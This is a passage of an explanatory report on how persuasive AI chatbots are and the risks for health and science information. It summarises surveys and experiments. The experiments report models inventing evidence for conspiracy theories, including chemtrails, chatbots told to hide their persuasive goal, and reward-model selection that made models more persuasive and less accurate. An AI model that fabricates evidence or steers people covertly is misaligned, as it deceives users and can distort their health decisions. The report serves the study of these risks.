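# The persuasiveness of large language models and the risks of relying on them for health and scientific information

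## How chatbots answer health and science questions, and how persuasion is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on large amounts of text, that writes answers to questions. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft Copilot are products built on LLMs. Many people now ask chatbots about symptoms, treatments and research findings. Others get an LLM's answer without asking for one, because search engines place it above their ordinary results. Some of these answers are wrong, and people sometimes believe them and act on them.

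Links to sources are the usual safeguard, but they protect readers less than one might expect. Readers may never open a link, the linked page may not support the claim, and a page that does support it may misreport the evidence.

### Who asks, and why

KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in late February and early March and found that 32% had used an AI chatbot for health information or advice in the past year, 29% for physical health and 16% for mental health. Many more had used health professionals (80%) and search engines (68%), though some search engine users presumably read AI-written summaries there.

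Other surveys give different totals, largely because they ask different questions. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, in which 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. That is two thirds of all chatbot users, who make up 51% of adults (Pew Research Center, 2026). In Pew's October 2025 survey, reported in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?*, only 22% said they got health information from chatbots "at least sometimes". The difference between the two Pew figures is not a measure of growth, because the question changed as well as the date. KFF (2026) is a better guide to growth. Its May poll found 29% using AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17%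 in June 2024. There is less data from outside the United States. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (eClinicalMedicine, 2026) repeats OpenAI's own count of more than 230 million people worldwide who use ChatGPT for health and wellness advice each week.

People turn to chatbots for health information mainly because they are quick. In KFF's winter poll, 65% of users named quick information as a major reason, 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36% felt more comfortable asking in private. About one in five could not afford a provider, and a similar share had no regular provider or could not get an appointment, rising to 38% among users under 30. Kikuchi and colleagues found that a quarter of all adults use chatbots to work out what is causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. A wrong answer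 about whether to go is hard to catch, because a doctor may never hear of it. Of the people who had asked about physical health, 58% told KFF that they later followed up with a provider.

Users do not seem to trust chatbots uncritically for health information. In Pew's October survey, 48% of users called the information highly convenient, but only 18% called it highly accurate.

### Two ways to make an answer

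The first way a chatbot can answer uses only what the model learned in training. The developer adjusts the model's internal numbers until it predicts well which words come next in an enormous collection of text. Its medical information is then held in those numbers, not in documents it could look up. When asked about a drug, the model composes a reply piece by piece from the patterns it learned. It composes references the same way, so it can cite papers that don't exist. Training also stops at some date, so the model may lack the latest clinical guidance. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a system will present the old guidance with the same confidence as settled knowledge.

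The second way is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software first fetches documents and the model then uses them to write an answer. AI search, for example, looks up web pages and has an LLM write an answer from them. The companies' own documentation describes the steps fairly well.

1. The model decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, the model searches when a request depends on current or changing information, and answers directly when it draws on established facts or science fundamentals. Many ordinary health questions could fall on the second side of that line.
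2. The model rewrites the question into search queries. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first send out "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, having seen the results, something narrower. Google calls its version "query fan-out": a question about a weedy lawn becomes several searches at once, one on herbicides, another on removing weeds without chemicals.
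3. A search system returns pages. Google uses its ordinary ranking systems for this.
4. Text from those pages goes into the model's context window, meaning the text it can take into account while writing. Newer versions of Anthropic's tool have the model filter the results first and drop whatever looks irrelevant.
5. The model writes the answer and attaches citations. In Anthropic's tool each citation carries the page's title, its address and up to 150 characters of its text.

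The reader usually sees only the final answer, not the pages that were dropped along the way. Retrieving the right page makes a faithful answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one, because the model still composes the sentences. OpenAI tells users to open a cited source and check that it supports the answer, and *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google's help page for the AI summaries in its search engine, warns that they "can and will make mistakes". DeVerna and colleagues stress that drawing on many sources at once also does not guarantee that reliable medical evidence gets priority among them.

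### Measuring persuasion

Persuasion here means a change in a person's belief, attitude or intention that a message causes, whether or not the message is true. KFF found that people who turn to social media or AI chatbots for health information at least weekly are more likely to endorse myths about vaccines, but a survey of this kind cannot show whether those sources caused the beliefs. Chatbots and social media may spread the myths, or people who already doubt vaccines may avoid doctors and go online instead; in the same poll, people without a trusted health care provider also endorsed the myths more often.

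An experiment can show whether talking to a chatbot changes people's views, because researchers randomly assign who talks to it. With enough participants, random assignment makes the groups alike on average in age, politics, prior doubts and everything else, including traits nobody measured. One group gets the persuasive message, while the control group gets nothing or something irrelevant. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), an experiment on policy views with models that included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each participant had a 75% chance of discussing a policy proposal with a chatbot and a 25% chance of chatting with it about travel. The control group also used a chatbot because half of the experiment's twelve topics concerned how people and chatbots interact, and merely using one might have changed someone's views on those topics.

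Researchers ask participants about a belief before and after the conversation. The effect is the average change in the chatbot group minus the average change in the control group. Subtracting the control group's change removes changes that would have happened anyway, such as people answering a little differently the second time they see a question. Better studies ask again days or weeks later, since a view reported a minute after a conversation may not last. However, some participants don't come back for the follow-up, and if the people who drop out of one group differ from those who drop out of the other, the groups are no longer alike.

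Studies use different scales, so researchers convert their results into a common unit. The usual one is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average:

d = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose a chatbot group and a control group rate how worthwhile a treatment is on a scale from 0 to 100, and both start at an average of 50. Afterwards the chatbot group averages 64 and the control group 52, a difference of 12 points. If the standard deviation is 25, then d = 12 / 25 = 0.48. Multiplying d by the standard deviation converts it back to 12 points. By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.48 puts the average person in the chatbot group above about 68% of the control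 group.

The same 12-point shift produces a larger d when participants' views are more alike. In a sample with a standard deviation of 15, for example, d would be 0.8. The average also doesn't show whether everyone shifted equally. Each person may have moved by 12 points, or a quarter of them by 48 and the rest not at all.

The measured effect also depends on what the comparison group received. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants that compared LLMs with human persuaders. It found a difference of 0.02 (Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples), effectively zero. The LLMs were about as persuasive as the humans, so the small figure doesn't mean that LLMs hardly persuade anyone. The models ranged from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all far behind today's, and results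 varied widely between studies.

### Belief, credibility, reliance and behaviour

Hölbling and colleagues also had to decide what counted as persuasion. Of their twelve estimates, ten concerned attitudes, one concerned an intention, and one concerned whether quiz takers followed the advice they received. Two of the ten attitude estimates were ratings of how effective readers found a message. Hölbling and colleagues warn that such ratings may overestimate persuasive success.

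A rating of that kind is closer to perceived credibility, which is how trustworthy, accurate or convincing a reader finds an answer. Persuasion is a change in the reader's opinion about the subject. Someone can admire a well-made case for a vaccine and remain as hesitant as before, or find a chatbot slightly dubious and still come away with a new belief.

Reliance means accepting or acting on an answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, treats trust as a subjective attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and notes that more trust does not necessarily bring more reliance. The Pew figures are consistent with this, since many people use a source for health information that few of them call highly accurate.

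*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) measured persuasion and reliance separately in one experiment. Participants rated their confidence in some experts from 0 to 100 and decided whether to approve a budget the experts recommended. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks and that the budget was too high, and participants answered both questions again. The change in confidence measured persuasion, and a switch from approving the budget to rejecting it measured reliance. The two measures can differ, since a participant whose confidence falls from 90 to 70 might still approve the budget, and one who was already wavering might reject it after a drop of two points.

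Overreliance is reliance on a wrong answer, so measuring it requires knowing the right one. The switch in the budget experiment can't measure overreliance, because approving the budget was neither correct nor incorrect. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) proposes controlled studies in which researchers plant errors and compare how often people follow the model to how often it is right.

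Very few studies observe what people actually do, such as whether they take a pill, get an injection, or stay at home with chest pain. Even the switch in the budget experiment was a stated decision with no real consequences. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online workers, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Thirty of these said they had followed the advice, and 12 said they had cross-checked it. Both shares were lower than for search engines or health websites, so it is hard to call chatbot users either reckless or careful. The sample is also small, and the workers were describing their own conduct from memory. Chat logs record what a user typed next, but mostly not the user's private beliefs or later decisions (*Signals, Evidence, and Context*, 2026).

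### From the evidence to the reader

A medical finding goes through three steps before it affects a chatbot user. First, someone turns evidence into a source, such as a research paper, a clinic's web page or a news story. Next, the model turns the source into an answer. Last, the reader interprets the answer, correctly or not, and may act on it. Each step can fail even if the other two succeed. A failure at the first step produces a distorted source, which is a real document that misstates, exaggerates or selectively reports the evidence. A failure at the second can produce an unsupported citation, whose source does not exist or does not support the claim attached to it.

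Some evidence suggests that choosing more credible websites would not by itself make AI summaries more faithful to their sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) checked 98,020 claims from 7,583 of Google's AI summaries, collected in March and April 2026, against the pages cited and found 11.0% of the claims unsupported. Whether a claim had support was almost unrelated to how credible the cited websites were, with a correlation of about 0.045, where 1 is a perfect match. This is a rough test because the credibility scores rate whole websites rather than single pages, and very few of the searches concerned health.

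An invented example shows what a reader can and cannot learn by opening a link. A company tests its throat lozenge on 40 people with colds. The colds last 7.1 days on average with the lozenge and 7.3 days with a dummy one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The company announces on its website that a clinical trial has shown that the lozenge shortens colds. Someone with a cough asks an AI search service what might help, and the answer includes the sentence "A clinical trial found that this lozenge shortens colds", with a link to the company's page.

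The careful reader opens the link and finds the same claim there, nearly word for word, which confirms that the second step, the citation, is accurate. If the page had been about throat sprays, the reader would have noticed the error. But the error is in the first step, between the trial and the company's page, and the reader would need the trial's own numbers to see it. The page also won't reveal a problem in the third step, where a reader whose cough has already lasted five weeks may need a doctor rather than a lozenge. The reader may even leave more confident than before, since citations can raise trust when the support behind them is weak.

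## What makes a chatbot persuasive: experiments with 42,000 people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is one of the largest studies of how chatbots change minds. The researchers had 19 LLMs argue with people in the UK about 707 political issues. The study is useful for other subjects, including health, because the researchers separately varied the model, its instructions, its training and the information it had about the user, so they could estimate how much each one adds to persuasiveness.

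The study's three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but some people took part more than once, so the number of individuals was 42,357. The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025. The newest models tested were GPT-4.5, Grok 3 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, all far behind the models of late 2026.

### What participants did

Each participant passed a short writing test, answered some questions about themselves and received one randomly chosen policy position on a subject such as public sector pay or mortgage rates. They rated their agreement on three scales from 0 to 100, which the researchers averaged, and explained their view in writing. The treatment group then exchanged messages with an LLM instructed to argue for the position, while the control group had no persuasive conversation. Afterwards everyone rated the position again.

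Across the conditions, agreement was on average 9.4 points higher in the treatment group than in the control group. Among people who initially disagreed with the position, the difference was 15.2 points. Participants could collect their fee after two exchanges, but the average conversation had seven and lasted nine minutes.

A month after talking with GPT-4o, people still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed up with people five to ten months after similar conversations with mostly newer models, and found that an effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9. They argue that an effect lasting months is hard to explain by participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. That is a fair argument about the remaining 1.9 points, but some of the 11 points that disappeared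 may still have been politeness.

### Model size, personalisation and conversation

Bigger models do persuade better, but not by much. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into a model's original training. A tenfold increase went with 1.6 more points of persuasion, or 1.8 among open models that the researchers had all post-trained in the same way. (Post-training is further training of a finished base model to shape how it behaves.)

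Among models post-trained by their developers, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), which are probably much larger. It also beat the August 2024 version by 3.5 points in a direct comparison, although the two are probably the same size. The researchers estimate that a hundredfold increase in compute would add only 3.2 points. OpenAI's post-training apparently had a larger effect, but the company has not published the details.

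Personalisation added even less. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and written reasons. In the later experiments they added age, gender, party, ideology and other details, and trained some models to use them. The gain averaged 0.4 points, compared with an effect of 8.5 points without personalisation, and no method added more than 1 point. However, every chatbot could read and respond to what the person typed during the conversation, so the comparison measures only the benefit of knowing about someone in advance.

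Conversations seem to be more persuasive than single messages. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by 3.6 points more. For GPT-4o the difference was 2.9 points. Some of the difference may be due to length rather than interaction, since a conversation usually contains far more than 200 words.

A single message can be nearly as persuasive as a conversation if it addresses the reader's own reasons. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. GPT-5.2 then argued against it, either in a conversation or in a single tailored message. The conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points out of 100, the message by 11.8, and a chat about something unrelated by 1.4. The message kept an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect, with a plausible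 range of 58% to 101%. An AI search answer is also a single message that responds to one person's question, so the lack of a conversation may not weaken it much.

### Instructions and post-training

The researchers' instructions to the model made a larger difference. They wrote eight prompts, including a basic one that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. The basic prompt produced an effect of 8.3 points. The most effective prompt, which told the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence, produced 10.6 points, 27% more than the basic prompt. The second-best prompt beat the basic one by 1.4 points.

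Deep canvassing and moral reframing, two techniques from research on human persuasion, did worse than the basic prompt. Deep canvassing means drawing out a person's views and listening before making any argument, and moral reframing means tying the position to values the person already holds. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that these techniques may be weak only when an AI uses them, perhaps because people find an AI less empathetic.

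The researchers also tried two kinds of post-training to make models more persuasive. One was supervised fine-tuning, which trained the model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. It added 0.3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Reward modelling worked better. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o, the reward model, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict, from a conversation so far, how far the participant's opinion would eventually shift. Without any further training, the chatbot then drafts at least 12 replies at every turn of a new conversation. The reward model scores them, and the participant sees only the one with the highest score.

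Reward modelling added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models, which averaged 7.3 points without it. For models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, it added only 0.6 points to an average of 9.8, possibly because their drafts resemble one another and leave less to choose from. The gain of up to 51% from post-training reported in the study's abstract probably refers to Llama 3.1 8B. According to the 2025 preprint, reward modelling raised that model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Llama 3.1 8B is small enough to run on a laptop, so a safeguard that only the big AI companies apply would not affect models like it.

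### Counting claims

The prompt that asked for facts did best, so the researchers measured the chatbots' information density, which is the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. "Rents rose by 9% last year" would count as one claim, and "we owe this to our children" as none. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from about 91,000 conversations. As a check, two professional fact-checkers counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts agreed well with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.87).

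Prompts that produced more claims were also more persuasive. The correlation was 0.77, but with only eight prompts, the uncertainty interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

Information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the experimental conditions, and for 75% among models that their developers had post-trained. These percentages describe differences between the averages of conditions (for example, one model with one prompt), not differences in how much individual people changed their minds.

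This evidence is correlational, because the experiments randomised which model and prompt each participant got but not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for facts may also make replies longer, more relevant or more authoritative in tone, any of which could make them more persuasive. The reward modelling results suggest that the number of claims does not fully explain persuasiveness. Reward modelling added 2.3 points to the open models but only 1.15 claims per conversation, and at 0.30 points each, those claims would account for about a third of a point. Presumably the reward model also picked better arguments.

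Costello and colleagues came closer to a direct test by randomly assigning some participants to a model instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. In their first experiment, which used GPT-4, these conversations lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 points for ordinary conversations. Facts and arguments therefore seem to be responsible for roughly two thirds of the effect. The experiment removed both together, so it cannot separate the effect of facts from that of the reasoning around them, and the model also used more stories and appeals to empathy in their place.

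Using fewer claims, rather than none, had no such effect. In another condition the model kept its replies short, which cut the average number of claims from 26 to 18. At 0.30 points per claim, that should have weakened the effect by about 2.5 points. Instead the short replies did slightly better, reducing belief by 13.8 points, and the statistical uncertainty makes a loss of more than 1.5 points unlikely. The two results may not conflict, because Costello and colleagues counted claims differently and studied conspiracy theories rather than policy questions. But the results suggest that a few facts can be enough when they address the reason a person gave.

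### Accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the claims were true. They used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each one from 0 to 100, and counted anything above 50 as accurate. Its ratings agreed well with those of the two fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate.

The more persuasive set-ups tended to be less accurate. With the information prompt, 62% of the claims from the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% for the other prompts. For GPT-4.5 the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment, and 72% and 82% in another. The March version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the August one, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. Reward modelling lowered the open models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning, which hardly affected persuasion, raised accuracy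 by 4.9 points.

The researchers then estimated what would happen if someone combined the most persuasive model, prompt, training and personalisation. The effect would rise from 9.4 points to 15.9. The number of claims per conversation would rise from 5.6 to 22.5 and the inaccurate share from 16% to 30%, so a participant would read roughly seven inaccurate claims instead of one.

Falsehoods might make a chatbot more persuasive, since one that can make up evidence can always produce the ideal statistic, or they might be a by-product of making many claims. To find out, the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information. This did not increase persuasion, and if anything reduced it by 0.7 points. However, this is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

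Across all the conditions, those with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues later found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Their participants could hardly tell the two apart. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much participants felt that the other side had lied or made things up.

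The by-product explanation therefore looks more likely, but it is not very reassuring, because false claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones, so a reader's scepticism will not filter them out. It is a separate question whether a chatbot can argue people into a false conclusion, rather than support a political opinion with some false claims.

The trade-off may be much weaker in newer models. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) reused the information prompt in July 2026 with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. Their 1,500 British participants discussed 60 of the original issues. The model made 2.0 claims per message, almost three times the average in the 2025 study, and the same checking procedure rated 95.7% of them accurate. Agreement still rose by 12.6 points. That figure is not comparable with the earlier 9.4 because it measures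 change before and after the conversation without a control group, and the issues were chosen from those on which people had proved easy to persuade.

This is a single model, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that accuracy still varied widely among the models they tested between October 2025 and May 2026. But it shows that a chatbot can make many claims, be persuasive and be mostly accurate at once. Checking claims one by one doesn't reveal what a chatbot has left out, though. These chatbots had instructions to argue for one side, and a conversation can contain only true statements and still omit everything on the other side.

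### Comparisons with human persuaders

If chatbots persuade by supplying information quickly, they should be more persuasive than people who can't type as fast. A meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues found almost no difference between LLMs and humans, but its literature search ended in May 2025, and seven of its twelve estimates come from experiments in which participants read a single message. A person with time to write one message is under much less pressure than one in a live chat. When the researchers also accounted for the model and the topic, LLMs did better relative to humans in conversations than in single messages, although they warn that twelve estimates are too few for such an analysis to be reliable.

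Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then set up live contests. They recruited several kinds of human persuaders, including debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and offered most of them prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had about eight paid hours to research them. The AI persuaders were models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all given the information prompt. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral subject.

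| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. They made more claims afterwards, but their persuasiveness improved so little that the change could have been due to chance.

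The coached debaters matched the AI only when the researchers limited it to human message length and speed. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI without these limits wrote 294 words almost instantly. With the limits, the AI's claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants also rated its arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less. Their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only about half as much.

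This supports the idea that information is what persuades people, but the restriction changed the length and speed of the messages and the number of claims together. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention another possibility, that long, rapid messages give people less opportunity to think of objections. They found, however, that the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

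Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, suggest instead that LLMs are more persuasive because they express more conviction. In their experiment, which is among those that Hölbling and colleagues pooled, Claude 3.5 Sonnet competed with humans who had an incentive to steer people towards right or wrong answers in a quiz. Claude did better at both, although its advantage wore off with repeated interactions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues looked for greater conviction in their own AI conversations and did not find it. Their AI persuaders used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, though also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce the AI's lead. Conviction may matter more in a quiz, where people have little other evidence to judge by, than in an argument over policy.

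People's tendency to see machines as neutral or knowledgeable seems to explain only a small part of why chatbots persuade them. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments and found that conversations had a larger effect on people who trusted AI more, but still lowered conspiracy belief by 10.7 points among people with low trust. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated made no difference, perhaps because 98% of participants without the label knew they were talking to an AI.

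Knowing the chatbot's purpose mattered more. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed some participants the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. The shift in opinion fell from about 13 points to 6.3, although the chatbot behaved the same way. Costello and colleagues told participants only that the AI would try to change their minds, and saw a much smaller drop, from 10.9 points to 9.1, which could be due to chance. Seeing the order to hide the goal may explain the difference. Facts seem to be less persuasive when people suspect the motives of whoever presents them, and someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about a symptom has little reason to be suspicious.

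### From political opinions to health decisions

Hackenburg and colleagues respond to some of the obvious objections to their study. Their participants were paid online workers, not a representative sample of the UK, but the findings hardly changed when the researchers weighted the results to match the census for age, sex and education. They also argue that comparisons between conditions, such as one prompt against another, should carry over to other people even if the exact size of the effects does not. They defend their choice of topics by pointing out that 707 issues is an unusually wide range.

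Hackenburg and colleagues concede that few people outside a paid survey may want to spend nine minutes on a dense political argument with a chatbot, which they call a critical bottleneck. This matters less for health, because someone worried about a lump starts the conversation and wants to read the answer.

Another difference is that the political chatbots were instructed to persuade, while an ordinary chatbot answering a health question is not, though this may matter less than it seems. When Costello and colleagues instructed a model to inform people rather than persuade them, while still giving relevant facts and counterarguments, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 11.6 points, about as much as when the model was trying to persuade. A thorough answer to a medical question also contains many specific claims, so it could change minds without anyone intending it to.

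It is less clear that changing people's opinions changes their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 to ask nearly 15,000 people in the UK to sign real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. Of eight strategies, the information prompt changed opinions most but gained the fewest signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. One experiment compared only eight strategies and the other only 15 conditions, so they could have missed a modest link between opinion and action.

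Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues think the two effects involve different people. Opinions changed mostly among those who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already did. By analogy, a chatbot might improve a sceptic's opinion of a vaccine without leading them to get vaccinated, but prompt someone who already approved of it to book an appointment. But signing a petition takes little effort, and the researchers list vaccination among the more demanding decisions that still need testing.

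## Whether chatbots persuade as well for false claims as for true ones

Much of the optimism about persuasive chatbots goes back to an experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo argued with people who believed conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), believers explained why they found a theory convincing, and the model responded to their evidence. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims true and none false, according to *EXPERT REACTION*, Scimex's briefing on the study.

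*Science*, which published the study, issued an expression of concern about it in 2026. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The finding seems to hold. The corrected data, which Costello, Pennycook and Rand released in September 2026, cover 2,044 believers and still show a drop of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that two independent experiments at Dartmouth College had reproduced the result (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

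The study raised the hope that chatbots are more persuasive when they argue for the truth. If they persuade by supplying facts, true claims should have an advantage, because they usually have more and better evidence behind them. But GPT-4 Turbo was asked only to argue against the theories, so the experiment could not show whether false claims would have persuaded people just as well.

### Arguing for and against the same theories

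Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, compared how well chatbots argue for and against conspiracy theories in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 out of 100 could take part, because committed believers and sceptics differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, the instructions explicitly allowed the model to invent evidence for either side.

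Some conspiracy theories are true, so the researchers also had an AI system with web access check each participant's theory. It rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for something false.

The table shows the average change in belief, in points out of 100. It leaves out GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, which mostly did not argue for the theories.

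| Experiment | Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| 2 | Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| 3 | Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| 4 | Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| 4 | Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When the model was free to lie, it was not consistently more persuasive when arguing for the true side. The true side's average advantage was probably no more than about one point in the first experiment and about 3.6 points in the second. Among the newer models, Gemini did better arguing against the theories, while Claude did better arguing for them.

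The researchers did not include a control group because people in earlier experiments, including in *Just the Facts* by Costello and colleagues, had hardly lowered their belief after chatting about something unrelated. If belief would have dropped slightly here too, the table slightly overstates the effect of arguing against the theories and understates the effect of arguing for them. Correcting for this would not strengthen the evidence for a truth advantage.

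OpenAI's safeguards made no visible difference in the second experiment. Standard GPT-4o tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. One participant began the conversation 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour, and ended it 99% confident after GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence.

People also liked the misleading chatbot better. In the first experiment, participants rated the amount of new information it gave them at 6.2 out of 10, compared with 5.1 for the chatbot that argued against the theory. They rated its arguments as stronger and its manner as more collaborative, and they thought the two chatbots were about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after conversations with the misleading chatbot and by 0.37 points after conversations with the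 other. The second experiment produced similar ratings, but the difference in trust could have been due to chance.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues suggest that an argument for a conspiracy theory seems more informative because it is more surprising. The participants also half believed the theories already, so the chatbot arguing for a theory was agreeing with them, while the one arguing against it was contradicting them. A company that judged its chatbot by user ratings would have preferred the misleading version.

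Some people were much more easily persuaded than others. Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in both directions, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. More educated people were slightly less susceptible. Political views, religiosity and age were not reliably associated with susceptibility.

### Where the truth did have an advantage

Promoting a theory tended to raise many people's belief in it slightly, while debunking led a smaller number to more or less abandon it, a difference the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found the same pattern in the fourth experiment. This is encouraging if the worry is that chatbots will create committed believers, but less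 so for health decisions, because a small change in belief may be enough to decide someone who is already wavering about a vaccine or a supplement.

Correction also reduced the false beliefs. Participants who had heard the case for a theory read a notice saying that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment, to 5.8 points below its starting level, and by 15.4 points in the second, to 3.2 points below. In the fourth experiment, people who had heard the case against a theory received the same kind of correction, and the effect of the debunking remained.

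The researchers say that the correction more than undid the harm, and people who received it did end up 3 to 6 points below their starting level. But those who heard only the case against their theory ended up 12 or 13 points below theirs, so the misleading conversation may still have had some effect after the correction. The comparison is not exact, because the correcting model had the narrower task of rebutting particular claims. The correction also came within minutes and included an admission that the AI had misled people, and users of ordinary chatbots cannot count on either.

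Debunking and promotion differed most in how they affected what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share each. Among participants who heard the case against the theory, the share who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Among those who heard the case for the theory from Claude or Grok, the share who would post in favour rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance. With Gemini there was no clear change. In conversations where the model argued for its assigned side, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as promotion did.

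Costello, Pelrine and colleagues think people are more careful about what they share than about what they privately believe, because spreading something false can damage their reputation. Even participants whose own belief had not moved towards the chatbot's side showed this asymmetry. The posts were hypothetical, but if people behave the same way on real platforms, false beliefs from chatbots may spread less easily than true ones. That would not protect the person who had the conversation, because taking a supplement or skipping an appointment happens in private and doesn't put their reputation at risk.

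### Telling the model to use only accurate claims

In the third experiment, the researchers removed the permission to invent evidence and told GPT-4o to persuade using only accurate and truthful arguments. An automated checker with web access rated 5.9% of the model's claims in support of a conspiracy theory as false, down from 22.8% with the standard model.

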